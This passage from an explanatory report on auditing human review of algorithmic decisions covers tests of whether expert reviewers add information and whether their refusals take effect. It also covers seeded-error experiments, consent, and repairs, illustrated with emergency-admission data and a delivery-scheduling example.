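Here X is the information available to the algorithm, Ŷ is the expert's decision and Y is the outcome. The formula means that once you know X, also knowing the expert's decision doesn't help you predict the outcome.

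As in the college study, the researchers randomly swap decisions within pairs of cases with the same recorded information. If the real set of decisions contains fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled sets, the experts probably used information that wasn't recorded.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit and could consult a standard risk score based on nine patient characteristics. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions would have increased the errors in 42 pairs, reduced them in 2, and made no difference in the rest. If the doctors had no information beyond the nine characteristics, those 44 pairs should have split roughly evenly, and a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

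Yet only 55 per cent of the doctors' decisions were right in hindsight, and they admitted 86 per cent of patients. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right for 79 per cent, but it would have sent home 27 per cent of those who needed hospital, compared with about 1 per cent for the doctors. A more cautious rule, admitting everyone above 1, would have been right for 60 per cent and sent home about 2 per cent of those who needed hospital. Some of the doctors' extra information may have come from talking with patients about blood-thinning medicine, which the score leaves out.

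Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether people are still useful. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that an organisation should ask whether human judgement can improve the best algorithm it could feasibly use.

When pairs aren't quite identical, the test also has to assume that experts treat very similar cases in much the same way. A bigdifficulty, which Alur and colleagues don't address, is that a decision may change the outcome. A patient may avoid readmission because a doctor admitted her the first time. For the delivery program, the auditor can avoid this problem by using the planners' blind verdict on each proposal as the outcome, since the party's answer can't affect that verdict. But with only 15 overrides, few pairs would contain different decisions, so the test could easily fail to detect knowledge the parties have.

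### Tracing a refusal

A reviewer may know that a proposal is wrong and refuse it, but the system may carry it out anyway. Jarmak says an effective gate connects the reviewer's decision to the point where the system enforces it, and recommends testing the gate with a failure experiment.

The auditor can extend the single trial with paper towels into a small experiment. She finds 40 harmless moves that the haulier would normally accept and, with the other parties' agreement, asks it to refuse a random 20. She follows all 40 through the program, the other parties' plans and the gate log. Suppose the lorry keeps its old time in 18 of the 20 refused cases (90 per cent), but also in 6 of the 20 accepted ones (30 per cent) because of traffic or later changes. The refusal would then have changed the arrival time in about 60 per cent of cases, rather than the 90 per cent suggested by the refused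 cases alone.

She should keep watching for several weeks, in case the program repeats the proposal or the supermarket chain gives the haulier less work. She also has to record the result for every party, including people who never saw the proposal, such as warehouse staff who stay late to load the lorry.

Passing this test doesn't prove that a refusal with serious consequences would succeed. The chain may readily accept a refusal over paper towels but apply much more pressure over frozen food on Christmas Eve. Real refusals of important moves, if there are any, are worth tracing individually.

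### When one test case affects another

Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that a judge's decision doesn't depend on whether she saw the recommendation in earlier cases. To make this more plausible, they used only first arrests. Deliveries are harder to separate because they share lorries, drivers and loading bays. If a shop keeps its nine o'clock delivery because its proposal was hidden, the next shop may have to wait, even though it is in the other group.

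The auditor can reduce this problem by randomising whole groups, such as all the deliveries from one depot on one day. But cases in a group tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent cases. With m cases per group and a correlation of r between them, the effective number of cases is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the 400 cases in the withholding test came in 20 daily groups of 20, with r at 0.1, they would give about as much information as 138 independent cases. The interval for the 24-point influence would widen from 17–31 points to about 12–36. The proposal's influence would still be clear, but a small effect could go undetected.

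Habits may also carry over from one day to the next. In the robot-car experiments, drivers did not give way significantly more often after researchers switched off automatic steering. Depot staff who see proposals only every other day may never return to deciding as they would without them. Longer blocks, or separate depots for each condition, would help, but would leave fewer groups to compare.

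Seeded errors need a stronger safeguard because other parties may act on them. If the haulier accepts an impossible delivery time, the warehouse may start loading before anyone explains that it was a test. A hidden marker in the execution system should block the proposal, and the auditor should test the block before she seeds any errors. The haulier may also phone the warehouse about a proposal that the warehouse can't see. If the parties normally discuss such changes, they should all see the seeded proposal, and the auditor should block it for all of them.

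Several reviewers may provide less protection than they seem to. If a move needs approval from two parties that each catch 35 per cent of errors, together they would stop about 58 per cent if their misses are independent, but only 35 per cent if they miss the same errors. Chen and Howe cite evidence that when one person misses a rare target, a second person tends to miss it too. The auditor should therefore measure how many errors the parties stop together instead of calculating it from their separate rates.

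### Consent and secrecy

Reviewers should know that the company runs tests, what it will do with the results, and whether individuals can face discipline, but they don't need to know which cases are tests. Chen and Howe told their participants about the added targets because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. A separate company such as the haulier should agree to the tests in its contract, which can also settle who pays if a test goes wrong.

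This openness affects the results. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people change how readily they report a target when they know someone is watching. If every reviewer has the same general notice, the effect should at least be similar across the groups, and it may fade over months.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Some airport screeners spot projected threats by their odd appearance, which could lead them to look for flaws in the image instead of weapons. Reviewers might similarly recognise seeded delivery proposals by their round numbers or a missing order code. After the test, the auditor can show reviewers a mixture of seeded and real errors and ask which were seeded. If they can tell, the catch rate partly measures their skill at spotting tests.

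The people affected by the decisions being tested need protection too. Nobody should put a false dose in Rosa's live medication list to see whether a clinician notices. The hospital could use a copy of an old case instead, though clinicians may behave differently when no patient is at risk. Withholding a useful warning can also cause harm, so a test that withholds one makes sense only while there is real doubt about whether the warning helps. Somebody should have the power to stop such a test early.

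### From results to repairs

A low catch rate shows that reviewers miss errors but doesn't explain why. Combining it with other results is more useful, especially if the auditor also varies how much time reviewers have or how many requests they receive.

| Pattern of results | Likely problem | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch many more errors when they get extra time | Decisions are due too soon | More time for each decision |
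| They catch errors in a short queue and miss them in a long one | Too many requests | Fewer approvals, with standing instructions for routine changes |
| They refuse most errors that they open, but many pass by timeout | Silence counts as consent | A different default, or a deadline in working hours |
| They refuse errors, but the outcome stays the same | The refusal isn't connected to the action | Connect it, then trace refusals again |
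| Seeing the proposal changes many decisions and makes them worse | Reviewers follow bad advice | Better proposals, or a provisional decision before reviewers see them |
| Seeing the proposal makes decisions better, and a large test finds no sign that reviewers add anything | The approval is a formality | Openly give the decision to the software |

In the delivery example, 24 of the 39 missed errors passed by timeout, so the default, which treats silence as approval, is a good first thing to change. But if silence meant refusal, all 400 proposals that took effect by timeout would have lapsed. At an error rate of 8 per cent, that is about 32 wrong moves and 368 sound ones. The chain could instead reverse the default only for moves of more than an hour and run the test again.

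If the haulier misses seeded errors even with a long deadline and a short queue, more time might not help, and the auditor should check whether the haulier fears losing work by refusing changes. Removing the penalty for refusing may be enough. If it isn't, and the haulier doesn't want to review every change, the chain and the haulier could agree on limits within which the program decides.

Openly giving a decision to software requires more evidence than a low catch rate. Alur and colleagues warn against treating their test as a recommendation to automate, and a small test may miss human expertise. The parties must also agree on the program's goal. If they do, the chain should remove the approval button, tell everyone that the program decides, name the person who is responsible for its rules, and give the haulier a way to contest a result.
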